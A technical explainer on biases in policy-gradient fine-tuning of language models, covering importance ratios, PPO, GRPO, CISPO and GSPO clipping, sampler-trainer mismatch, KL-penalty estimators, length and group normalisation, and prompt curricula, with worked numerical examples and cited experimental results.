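| Backpropagation through loops | No sampling between loops | None | None from the loops | Grows with the number of loops |

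## Correcting for reused samples and KL penalties

The score-function estimator is unbiased only if the current policy sampled the responses and the reward does not depend on the policy's parameters. Many training runs break the first condition by reusing each batch of rollouts for several updates, and many break the second by penalising the policy for moving away from a reference model. In either case, the code can run without errors and log plausible numbers while computing the wrong gradient.

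### The importance ratio

Let μ be the policy that sampled the responses and π_θ the current one. Multiplying and dividing by μ(y) turns an average over the current policy into an average over the samples that exist:

E_{y∼π_θ}[f(y)] = Σ_y μ(y) · [π_θ(y)/μ(y)] · f(y) = E_{y∼μ}[ρ(y) · f(y)]

The term in brackets is the importance ratio ρ. The identity holds only if μ gives some probability to every response that the current policy can produce, because reweighting cannot account for responses that never appear in the data.

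If the rollouts for the two-token model came from an older policy that chose *a* 90% of the time instead of 50%, the ratio is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for rollouts that start with *a* and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the others. Weighting the rewards by these ratios corrects their mean from 0.74 to 0.5.

The true gradient for u is 0.15. Without ratios, the estimate averages 0.35 with no baseline and 0.054 if the trainer subtracts the mean reward of 0.74. The baseline changes the average because the score for u averages 0.4 over the old samples instead of zero. With ratios, the estimate averages 0.15 with or without the baseline.

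Reweighting adds noise. The effective sample size, 1/E_μ[ρ²] as a share of the batch, measures how much information remains. In this example it is 36%, so 100 reweighted rollouts are roughly as informative as 36 fresh ones.

In code, the surrogate loss is −ρ·A. Since ∇ρ = ρ·∇log π_θ, the gradient of the loss is the usual product of advantage and score, multiplied by −ρ. If the current policy sampled the data, the ratio ρ equals 1 but its gradient is still the score, so replacing ρ with the constant 1 would remove the whole gradient.

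### One ratio per token or per response

The ratio for a response is the product of its tokens' ratios. A 5,000-token response has a ratio of about 148 if every token's ratio is 1.001, and about 0.007 if every token's ratio is 0.999. A few responses with large ratios would then dominate the batch. One remedy is to reject responses with extreme ratios. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes a version in which each response gets one weight and is accepted or rejected as a whole.

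Most trainers instead weight each token by its own ratio. This has much less variance, but as Yu and colleagues note, it corrects only for the choice of the next token, not for the probability of reaching the text before it. In the example, token ratios give u its correct gradient of 0.15. The answer tokens have ratios of 1 because v_a and v_b have not changed, so their gradients still reflect that the old policy sampled *a* more often. The average gradient is 0.144 for v_a and 0.016 for v_b, when both should be 0.08.

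### PPO's clip

PPO limits the effect of reused samples by replacing ρA with

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip(·) moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

| Ratio | Advantage | ρA | Clipped version | Smaller of the two | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | zero |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | −1.3 × score |
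| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 × score |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | zero |

In the first row, earlier updates have already made a good token 30% more likely. The minimum is the constant 1.2, whose derivative is zero, so this token no longer contributes to the gradient. In the second row, a bad token has become more likely, perhaps because updates for other tokens raised its probability. The minimum still contains the ratio, so the token still contributes a gradient that lowers its probability.

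A clipped token's probability can still move further, because other tokens' gradients change the shared parameters. The clip also sets no upper limit on the weight of a token with a negative advantage, so the training library verl adds a second bound. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) set this bound at a ratio of 3 in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*.

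### What GRPO, CISPO and GSPO do with clipped tokens

GRPO applies PPO's rule to each token, with the group-based advantage. The upper limit affects rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 0.01 loses its gradient once its probability reaches 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer MiniMax, identifies this as the main reason GRPO performed poorly in its early experiments. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" were rare in the base model. Their ratios rose sharply in the first update on a batch, and the clip then excluded them from later ones. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch, so most of the training on these words was lost.

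MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, caps the weight and keeps the token:

stop(min(ρ, cap)) · A · log π_θ

With a cap of 1.2, a token with a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of +1 contributes 1.2 times its score to the gradient in CISPO, but nothing in PPO. The cap adds some bias. CISPO also keeps raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage however far it has already risen, whereas PPO stops once the ratio passes the clipping limit.

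MiniMax compared GRPO, DAPO and CISPO by training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics with each. On AIME 2024, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy in half the training steps. MiniMax later used CISPO to train the family of models described in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). Outside MiniMax, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which CISPO had the highest performance ceiling among recent algorithms.

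Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, go the other way and clip whole responses. Their method, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

s = [π_θ(y | x) / μ(y | x)]^(1/|y|)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The response with a ratio of 148 has s = 1.001. Because averaging keeps s close to 1, Zheng and colleagues used narrow limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO. That response is above the upper limit, so if its advantage is positive, all 5,000 of its tokens lose their gradient.

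| Method | Ratio | Effect of passing the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | One per token | The token loses its gradient if it has already moved the way its advantage favours |
| GSPO | Geometric mean over the response | Every token in the response loses its gradient, under the same condition |
| CISPO | One per token | The token keeps its gradient, with its weight held at the cap |

Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a model derived from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch. GSPO reached higher rewards and better benchmark results with the same compute, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. It also trained stably without replaying the choice of experts, which GRPO needed to do.

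The explanation in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* is less convincing than its results. The paper argues that a token's ratio cannot correct anything because it comes from a single draw from the next-token distribution. But a single weighted draw is still unbiased for that distribution, and a batch averages over many draws. GSPO's ratio is not a true importance ratio either, since it can shrink a response's true ratio of 148 to 1.001. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weights from a close variant of GSPO and kept only the clipping. The learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped, so the benefit probably comes from which responses GSPO excludes.

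*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that clipping by the average can miss large local changes, because they can cancel out or become negligible in the average. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.3 and the rest have ratios of 1, then s is 1.00026, and GSPO keeps the token that GRPO would clip. When GSPO rejects a response, it also discards tokens whose probabilities had hardly changed.

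*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a compromise in which the trainer excludes a whole response only if it has a negative advantage and the current policy has diverged too far from the policy that sampled it.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Reusing a batch is only one reason for the ratio to differ from 1. Another is the numerical gap between the sampling engine and the training software. Li and colleagues separate the two causes by calculating a third probability, with the sampler's weights but the trainer's software. If q is the probability that the sampler used, then

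log π_θ − log q = (log π_θ − log π_old) + (log π_old − log q)

The first bracket is the policy lag, which comes from updates since the sampler last received new weights. The second is the numerical discrepancy between the two programs.

Many trainers calculate the "old" probabilities themselves instead of using the sampler's. The PPO ratio then contains only the first bracket. On the first update it is exactly 1 for every token, however much the sampler's and trainer's probabilities differ, so neither the ratio nor the clip corrects for the difference.

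In *MiniMax-M1*, this mismatch kept the reward from growing. The correlation between the two programs' token probabilities was about 0.9. MiniMax traced most of the error to the layer that produces the logits. Running that layer at 32-bit precision raised the correlation to about 0.99, and training then worked.

### How a small disagreement grows

It is not obvious why such errors matter, since fine-tuning on text from an entirely different model is usually stable. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference by splitting the average update after a given stretch of text into two parts:

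E_q[R·s] = E_q[R]·E_q[s] + Cov_q(R, s)

Here s is the score of the next token. The covariance shows which tokens lead to higher rewards. The other term, called drift, depends on the rewards only through their mean. In the two-token example, the uncorrected estimate of 0.35 for u is the sum of a drift of 0.74 × 0.4 = 0.296 and a covariance of 0.054.

With on-policy data, the average score is zero, so there is no drift. Otherwise, drift moves the trainer's probabilities towards the sampler's where the expected advantage is positive, and away from them where it is negative. The error compounds because the sampler is a distorted copy of the trainer, and after each update it receives the new weights and distorts them again. If the sampler were a fixed teacher, the drift would be harmless because the trainer would converge to the teacher.

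Subtracting a group's mean reward does not remove drift, because it only makes the advantages sum to zero over the whole group. The expected advantage is still positive partway through a promising solution and negative after a mistake.

An exact importance ratio removes the drift, but capping the ratio brings some of it back. Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract the average score itself, which they call score centering. On the logits, the usual gradient of A·(1[k sampled] − π_k) becomes

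A · (1[k sampled] − q_k)

*Sampler Replay* (2026) proves that score centering gives the same gradient the trainer would get if it used the sampler's logits in the forward pass, replacing its own probabilities with the sampler's. Storing the sampler's full distribution for a large batch could take 20 terabytes, but in Marek and Ryabinin's tests, the 128 most likely tokens at each position were enough, and the running time was within 1% of the other methods.

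Score centering removes only the drift. In the two-token example, it leaves a gradient of 0.054 for u, which has the right sign but is barely a third of the true gradient because the old policy rarely sampled *b*. Score centering should therefore work best when the sampler's policy is close to the trainer's.

### Tests of the corrections

Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics with a quantized sampler, which stores numbers at lower precision to run faster. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, training without a correction was stable and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When they also reduced the sampler's stored attention keys and values to 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and capping token ratios at 2 reached 51%. In the harshest setting, with 8-bit integers and 4-bit integer keys and values, score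 centering reached 30%, capped ratios reached 12%, and every other method stayed below 5%.

Li and colleagues separated the effects of quantization and lag. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The stale sampler kept its initial weights throughout. The table shows accuracy on test problems. The untrained model scored 8.2%, and on-policy training raised this to 46.5%.

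| Correction | Quantized sampler | Stale sampler | Quantized and stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| PPO clip | 26.2% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Token ratio, capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Capped ratio and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

The numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 nats per token, so removing the drift was enough. The lag grew with every update, and the bias remaining in each update increased the next lag. Importance ratios interrupt this loop temporarily. On Qwen3-1.7B, they stopped working at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below one half. Li and colleagues suggest copying the trainer's weights to the sampler at that point. Doing so prevented later collapses.

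Whether PPO fails here depends on which policy its ratio treats as "old". Li and colleagues used the trainer's weights from just before each batch, so the ratio left out both kinds of mismatch. Marek and Ryabinin used the sampler's recorded probabilities, and PPO worked despite staleness but failed under quantization.

Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch severe so that differences would appear in short runs. Yu and colleagues tested a more ordinary mismatch in three mixture-of-experts models. They start from the fact that the same disagreement between programs changes the ratio more when the token's probability p is lower. If the odds of a token differ by a factor of 2, the ratio is 1.5 at p = 0.5 but only 1.01 at p = 0.99. A fixed cap therefore mostly affects unlikely tokens. Their method, calibrated importance sampling, uses a cap of 1 + 2.3(1 − p), which is 2.15 at p = 0.5 and 1.02 at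 p = 0.99.

Each model was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy averaged over five mathematics tests and three training runs.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.99% | 35.83% | 68.26% |
| Exact token ratio | 32.48% | 35.47% | 68.72% |
| Ratio with a fixed cap | 31.40% | 36.02% | 69.14% |
| GSPO | 28.90% | 36.47% | 69.23% |
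| Calibrated cap | 34.78% | 37.16% | 69.88% |

The calibrated cap performed best on all three models, but on the two stronger ones it gained less than two points over no correction. Exact ratios did worse than no correction on one model, presumably because of their variance.

A correction can also seem to work only because the run is short. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that capping ratios or discarding extreme ones sometimes delayed a collapse without preventing it, and proposed scheduling the learning rate instead.

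### Truncated sampling

A single sampling setting can cause a larger mismatch. Sampling engines often restrict each draw to the k most likely tokens (top-k), or to the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold (top-p), while the trainer usually calculates probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and the sampler keeps only the first two, drawing them with probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22. If every response had an advantage of +1, there would be nothing to learn, yet the average gradients on the logits would be +0.078, +0.022, −0.08 and −0.02. Training would push the probabilities of the two tokens that the sampler never draws toward zero.

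Importance ratios hardly help. The ratio is 0.9 for both remaining tokens, so it shrinks every gradient by 10% without changing its direction. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) found that token ratios left 98% of the drift in place in an experiment on a model with 2 billion parameters. They also warn that vLLM, a common sampling engine, returns the probabilities from before truncation by default, so the ratio is 1 and the correction has no effect.

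Wang and colleagues prove that with truncated sampling, a constant positive advantage lowers the policy's entropy and a negative one raises it. Even when the advantages in a group average zero across responses, their average per token can be nonzero, because long responses contribute more tokens. If a correct response of 100 tokens has an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one of 300 tokens has −0.5, the average per token is −0.25. This explains why entropy rose in their runs when overlong responses counted as failures and fell when those responses were left out of the loss. With untruncated sampling, the runs were indistinguishable.

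The remedy is for the trainer to divide each token's probability by the total probability of the tokens the sampler kept. For truncated sampling, this is identical to score centering. On a 9-billion-parameter model, it raised test accuracy by 8.8 points over uncorrected training after ten steps. A baseline that set the average advantage per token to zero gained 8.2 points. Neither made a difference when sampling was exact. *Stale but Stable* (2026) uses a simpler approach, turning off truncation during training.

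None of these errors occurs because tokens are discrete. A robot that learns continuous movements from an old policy's data also needs importance ratios, because the samples come from one distribution and the objective is defined over another.

### The two terms of a KL penalty

The second kind of error can occur even with perfectly on-policy data. Many training runs subtract a KL penalty from the expected reward, to stop the policy from losing its command of language or exploiting a reward model's mistakes:

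KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π_θ}[ log π_θ(y) − log π_ref(y) ]

The parameters appear twice, in the distribution that generates y and in the quantity being averaged. For any such quantity f_θ, the product rule gives

∇E[f_θ(y)] = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y)·f_θ(y) + Σ_y π_θ(y)·∇f_θ(y) = E[f_θ·∇log π_θ] + E[∇f_θ]

The first term accounts for changes in the policy's probability of producing each response, and the second for changes in the value of f on a fixed response. Code that adds an estimate of the penalty to the reward computes only the first term, because a stop-gradient makes the reward a constant. Adding the estimate to the loss instead gives only the second term, because backpropagation cannot pass through the sampling step.

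Take two outcomes with probabilities (0.8, 0.2) under the policy and (0.5, 0.5) under the reference, and differentiate with respect to the first outcome's logit. The score is 0.2 for the first outcome and −0.8 for the second. The log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref), which is the simplest estimate of the divergence and goes by the name K1, is 0.470 or −0.916. The true gradient is

0.8 × 0.470 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.916) × (−0.8) = 0.222

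Gradient descent on the penalty therefore lowers the logit, which moves the policy back towards the reference.

Putting K1 in the reward gives exactly this calculation. Putting it in the loss gives the average of ∇log π_θ, which is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so the penalty has no effect on average, whatever its coefficient, and only adds noise. The average logged value is still correct, at 0.193, so the error doesn't show up in the log.

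The other common estimate is K3. With r = π_ref/π_θ, it is

K3 = r − 1 − log r

It has the same average as K1 but is never negative, and here its standard deviation is 0.20 instead of 0.55. Its derivative is (1 − r)·∇log π_θ. The ratio r is 0.625 for the first outcome and 2.5 for the second, so K3 in the loss gives

0.8 × 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−1.5) × (−0.8) = 0.300

This is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). It still points towards the reference, but its size can be very different from that of the true gradient. For a policy of (0.99, 0.01), the true gradient is 0.045, while K3 in the loss gives 0.49. Nearly all of that 0.49 comes from the second outcome, which has a 1% chance of being sampled.

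K3 in the reward is worse. It gives 0.222 − 0.300 = −0.078, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference.

| Estimate | Placement | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| True value | | 0.222 |
| K1 | Reward | 0.222 |
| K1 | Loss | 0 |
| K3 | Reward | −0.078 |
| K3 | Loss | 0.300 |
| K3 | Reward and loss | 0.222 |

Another estimate, K2, is half the square of the log-ratio. Its average differs from the true KL divergence, but *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that it gives the correct gradient when placed in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses K3's value in the forward pass and K2's gradient in the backward pass. For a long response, however, this corrects only each token's own divergence. It omits an early token's effect on how far later text diverges from the reference, an effect that K1 includes when it is placed in the reward.

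This error arises partly because tokens are discrete. If the outcome were sampled from a normal distribution, backpropagation could pass through the sample, and K1 in the loss would give the correct gradient. Backpropagation can't pass through a sampled token, so the programmer has to add the missing term using the score.

### "A Comedy of Estimators"

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested whether these differences matter in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH training set, using on-policy data, leave-one-out baselines and five responses per prompt, each up to 1,024 tokens long. They varied the penalty coefficient β from 0.05 to 1.

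| Placement | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| K1 in loss | Zero on average | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in loss | Biased, towards the reference | Stable |

The results match the two-outcome example. K1 in the loss should behave like no penalty, and it did in the stable runs. Shah and colleagues attribute the instability of the other runs to the added noise. K3 in the loss, which GRPO popularised, was stable despite its bias.

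They then compared the two stable placements on tests similar to the training data (two sets of mathematics problems) and on tests that differed from it (college physics, chemistry and biology). Training with K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy on all of them. The table shows the average relative improvement over training with K3 in the loss.

| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, β = 0.05 | 6.21% | 19.06% |
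| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These gains are relative, so a 6.21% improvement on an accuracy of 50% would give 53.1%. The comparison holds β fixed, although the penalty's strength at the same β can differ between the two placements. Smaller values of β gave better results with both placements, so some of K1's advantage could come from a weaker penalty. A fairer test would tune β separately for each. In a shorter run with Qwen2.5-7B, using either K1 or K3 in both the reward and the loss also beat using K3 in the loss alone, as the two-term formula would suggest.

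The penalty did not always help. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the model did best with no penalty. The penalty helped more with stale data. On Countdown, with rollouts up to 20 updates old, training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but unstable with no penalty or with either of the other two combinations.

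With stale data, even K1 in the reward is biased unless the trainer also applies importance ratios. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies K3 by the token's importance ratio ρ and puts the product in the loss. If the ratio remains differentiable, the product rule gives

∇(ρ·K3) = ρ·K3·∇log π_θ + ρ·∇K3

The ratio ρ corrects for the old sampling distribution, and its derivative supplies the missing score term. In the two-outcome example with fresh data, ρ is 1, and the score term averages −0.078 while the other term averages 0.300, which add up to the correct 0.222. A stop-gradient on ρ would remove the score term and leave 0.300. For a full response, the token-level ratio still leaves out the effect of early tokens on later divergence.

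## Finding where an output sets the size of its own update

The surrogate loss multiplies each token's log-probability by an advantage. Training code usually multiplies it by other numbers as well:

L = −(1/N) Σ_i w_i · stop(A_i) · Σ_t m_i,t · log π_θ(y_i,t | x, y_i,<t)

Here N is a constant, w_i is a weight for response i, and m_i,t is a mask that is 1 for tokens that count towards the loss and 0 for the rest. The model's text can determine all three factors inside the sums. A long response may get a smaller weight, a response that hits the token limit may get a mask of 0 on every token, and the advantage depends on how the other rollouts in the group did.

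A weight that depends on the response acts as part of the reward. With a fixed baseline b, the average update follows the gradient of E[w(y)·(R(y) − b)] instead of E[R(y)]. This is a design fault in the loss. The software computes that gradient correctly, and extra rollouts only estimate the wrong target more precisely. Extra rollouts do help when every rollout in a group fails, which is a limit of sampling. In that case the estimator is right on average, but most batches contain no success to learn from. Both problems would also arise with continuous actions, so neither depends on tokens being discrete.

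### Dividing by length

GRPO averages the token losses within each response before averaging over responses, so w_i = 1/|y_i|. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 then gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, and 0.001 if it has 1,000. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. It argued that dividing by length could explain some of the growth in response length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without prior instruction fine-tuning. Many people had read that growth as a sign of improving reasoning.

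The two-token model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that after answering, the model either stops at 100 tokens or carries on to 1,000, with equal probability, and that carrying on never changes the reward. The true gradient for this choice is zero. But with a baseline of 0.5 and division by length, the gradient on the logit for carrying on is +0.00056 after a wrong answer and −0.00056 after a correct one. Dividing by length also shrinks the gradient for u, which controls the useful choice, from 0.15 to 0.00083, so the gradient towards carrying on after a wrong answer is about two thirds as large as the gradient towards the better approach.

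If one logit controlled length in both cases, the push to shorten correct responses and the push to lengthen wrong ones would cancel. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that the bias is mild in GRPO, where correct and wrong responses contribute about equally to the gradient, and stronger in GSPO. *Cliff* (2026) derives that GRPO's net pressure on length has the same sign as the difference in length between correct and incorrect rollouts, and concludes that a model cannot exploit length alone. But even if the net pressure over the group is zero, a model could still learn to stop early after a success and ramble after a mistake, provided it can tell the two apart. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than fine-tuning on correct ones alone.

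*On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues) explains that unequal weights also affect text that rollouts share. For example, four rollouts might open with the same words, two of them correct and 100 tokens long, and two wrong and 1,000 tokens long. The correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so with equal weights their pushes on the opening cancel. Dividing by length instead leaves a net push of +0.018, which makes the opening more likely even though these rollouts contain no evidence that it helped.

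Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of the response's own length. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with GRPO and Dr. GRPO, and responses grew under both while the reward was rising. When the reward began rising more slowly, responses kept growing under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, though the pattern is what we would expect from it.

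Liu and colleagues found this division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, including those in the popular libraries trl, OpenRLHF and verl, even though PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, where every sequence fills the context and so the length is constant.

Logging the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately can reveal this effect. Growth in overall length is ambiguous, since longer reasoning often helps. A much stronger sign is that wrong answers keep getting longer after the reward has levelled off.

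Removing the length bias with a constant denominator adds noise, because long responses then supply most of the gradient's variance. He, Luo and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *VL Norm* that variance grows with length, using 128 responses to one mathematics problem. Their alternative weights each response by the inverse of its length and rescales the weights to a constant sum. With this weighting, DAPO reached 86.6% accuracy on Countdown in 375 steps instead of 1,000. Their proof that the method is unbiased treats the lengths as fixed, but the lengths depend on what the model samples. A wrong answer of 100 tokens still gets ten times the weight of one with 1,000, so the method reduces noise by bringing back the bias that Dr. GRPO removed.

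DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object in *Balanced Aggregation* that the side with longer responses then dominates. For example, if wrong answers average 2,000 tokens and correct ones 500, the wrong side has four times the weight. They call this a bias, but the exact score-function estimator has the same imbalance because it adds up the scores of all tokens. The imbalance does no harm on average while the scores average to zero. With off-policy data, the scores no longer average to zero, and the imbalance can add to the drift that Marek and Ryabinin described.

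Huang and colleagues instead average separately over the tokens of correct responses and those of wrong responses, then combine the two averages according to the number of responses in each group. Across the four combinations of two models and two training sets, this method gave the highest final accuracy in three but the highest peak accuracy in only two.

The choice may matter less for accuracy than the dispute suggests. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used over 400,000 GPU-hours to compare design choices, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model. In a first comparison, giving each prompt equal weight reached the highest performance ceiling. Later tests reversed one choice at a time in the final recipe, and most variants reached a similar ceiling, differing mainly in how much computing power they needed. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought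 Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its experiments on training with only correct or only wrong responses, this time using the Dr. GRPO version, and found the same trends.

### Dividing by the group's spread

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which the sampled responses determine. For pass/fail rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update from a group of G rollouts with k successes, before any division by length, is

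σ · (mean score of correct responses − mean score of wrong ones), with σ = √(k(G − k))/G

Without the division, a group's weight is proportional to σ² instead of σ. A group with one success in eight has a σ of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an evenly split group, so it gets 66% of the even group's weight with the division and 44% without it.

Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, in large groups, the division changes the objective from the success probability p to 2·arcsin(√p). The gain from a small improvement in p is then multiplied by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and 4.6 for one that it solves 5% of the time. With groups of eight rollouts, the multipliers are only 1.9 and 2.5. The second falls further because most groups for the harder prompt contain no successes. The shift was similarly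 small in Bay and Yearick's simulation with groups of eight, where prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the gradient with the division and 14.3% without it.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such rescaling to the plain success probability and expect the best choice to depend on the task. Khatri and colleagues got similar performance whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, divided by the whole batch's, or did not divide at all. The batch version is the safer default because it scales every prompt by nearly the same number.

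The group version can go badly wrong when the reward combines several terms. Suppose all eight rollouts fail, but four get a length penalty of 0.001. The standard deviation is 0.0005, so dividing by it produces advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers had been correct. *EFRame* (2025) warns that wrong answers can earn a positive advantage just for being shorter, and uses pass/fail rewards wherever possible. Logging each group's standard deviation, and the part of the reward that produced it, reveals the problem.

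### When every rollout gets the same reward

For a prompt with success probability p, all G rewards are equal with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, in which case every advantage is zero.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | almost 0% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |

Real datasets contain many such prompts. Bay and Yearick used Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would have equal rewards. The model had solved about 11% of the problems in either all or none of 64 attempts, so those problems would give equal rewards at any group size Bay and Yearick could test.

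All-fail groups do not bias the gradient estimate. If a single logit controls the success probability p, and p is 5%, the true gradient is 0.0475. With a leave-one-out baseline and groups of eight, the estimate is zero 66% of the time. The rest of the time, the group has both successes and failures and the estimate averages 0.14, so the overall average is 0.0475.

Changing the loss cannot supply successes that the model never samples, whether it fails from inability or on purpose. At a success rate of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A better estimator would not help much either, because even the exact gradient for the logit would be only 0.001. Davis and Recht conclude that fine-tuning cannot make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. Changing the task helps, for example by using easier prompts,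 hints, partial credit or worked examples.

When the reward contributes nothing to the update from an equal-reward group, a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, which rewards uncertainty in the policy, can still affect it. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that excluding these groups from both terms reduced instability on hard prompts but did not eliminate it, and that training on those prompts was most stable with neither term. Equal-reward groups also shrink the average update if the code counts them in the average. Khatri and colleagues reached a higher performance ceiling by leaving them out.

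A useful number to log is the share of prompts with unequal rewards, which *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines as a measure of usable signal. It is better to also log all-fail and all-pass prompts separately, since a rise in all-pass prompts usually means that the model has learned to solve them. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail prompts and relative performance across checkpoints. This correlation does not show how much the missing gradients hurt performance, because weaker checkpoints fail more prompts anyway.

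### Refilling the batch and choosing prompts

DAPO discards groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong, and keeps sampling other prompts until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025) reports accuracy on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-32B as its techniques accumulate:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + truncated responses excluded from the loss | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
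| + gradual penalty near the length limit | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + equal-reward groups replaced | 50% |

Replacing the groups added the most, though each technique's gain depends on the order in which they were added. Generating the discarded rollouts also uses computing power. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) found that DAPO reached the same accuracy as a method that chose its prompts in advance, but generated about twice as many rollouts.

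Whether refilling the batch changes the objective depends on how the trainer does it. If the trainer moves on to another prompt, hard prompts enter the batch less often but contribute more when they do, so their relative weight stays the same. If it retries the same prompt until the rewards differ, every prompt enters the batch and the hard ones gain weight. For GRPO with eight rollouts, the formula in *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mixed group a multiplier of 7.4 at a success rate of 5% and 1.9 at 50%. Bay and Yearick's simulation, which retried prompts this way, learned the hardest quarter of the prompts fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

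A curriculum avoids the waste by predicting which prompts will give mixed results. Koyluoglu's method works as follows.

1. Before training, the model answers every prompt eight times, and the trainer sorts the prompts into nine bins by the number of correct answers.
2. For each bin, the trainer keeps an estimate of the spread of rewards within a group, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.
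3. To choose a prompt, it draws a random value from each bin's estimated range, picks the bin with the highest value, and takes a random prompt from it. This is Thompson sampling, which occasionally tries bins whose value is uncertain.
4. After the update, it adjusts the estimates for the bins it used and raises the uncertainty of the others, so that it will return to them later.

Qwen3-1.7B started at 37.5% on held-out mathematics problems. With the learning rate and batch layout tuned separately for each method, its best result was 41.6% with uniformly chosen prompts and 42.9% with the curriculum. The curriculum's improvement was about a third larger, but the difference is only 1.3 points and is based on two runs per setting. Sorting the prompts once, without updating the estimates afterwards, recovered half to two thirds of the gain.

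The initial sorting requires eight answers to each of 37,970 prompts, or about 304,000 rollouts. That is more than nine times as many as in the largest training run in the comparison, so the method saves computing power only if many runs share the same sorting.

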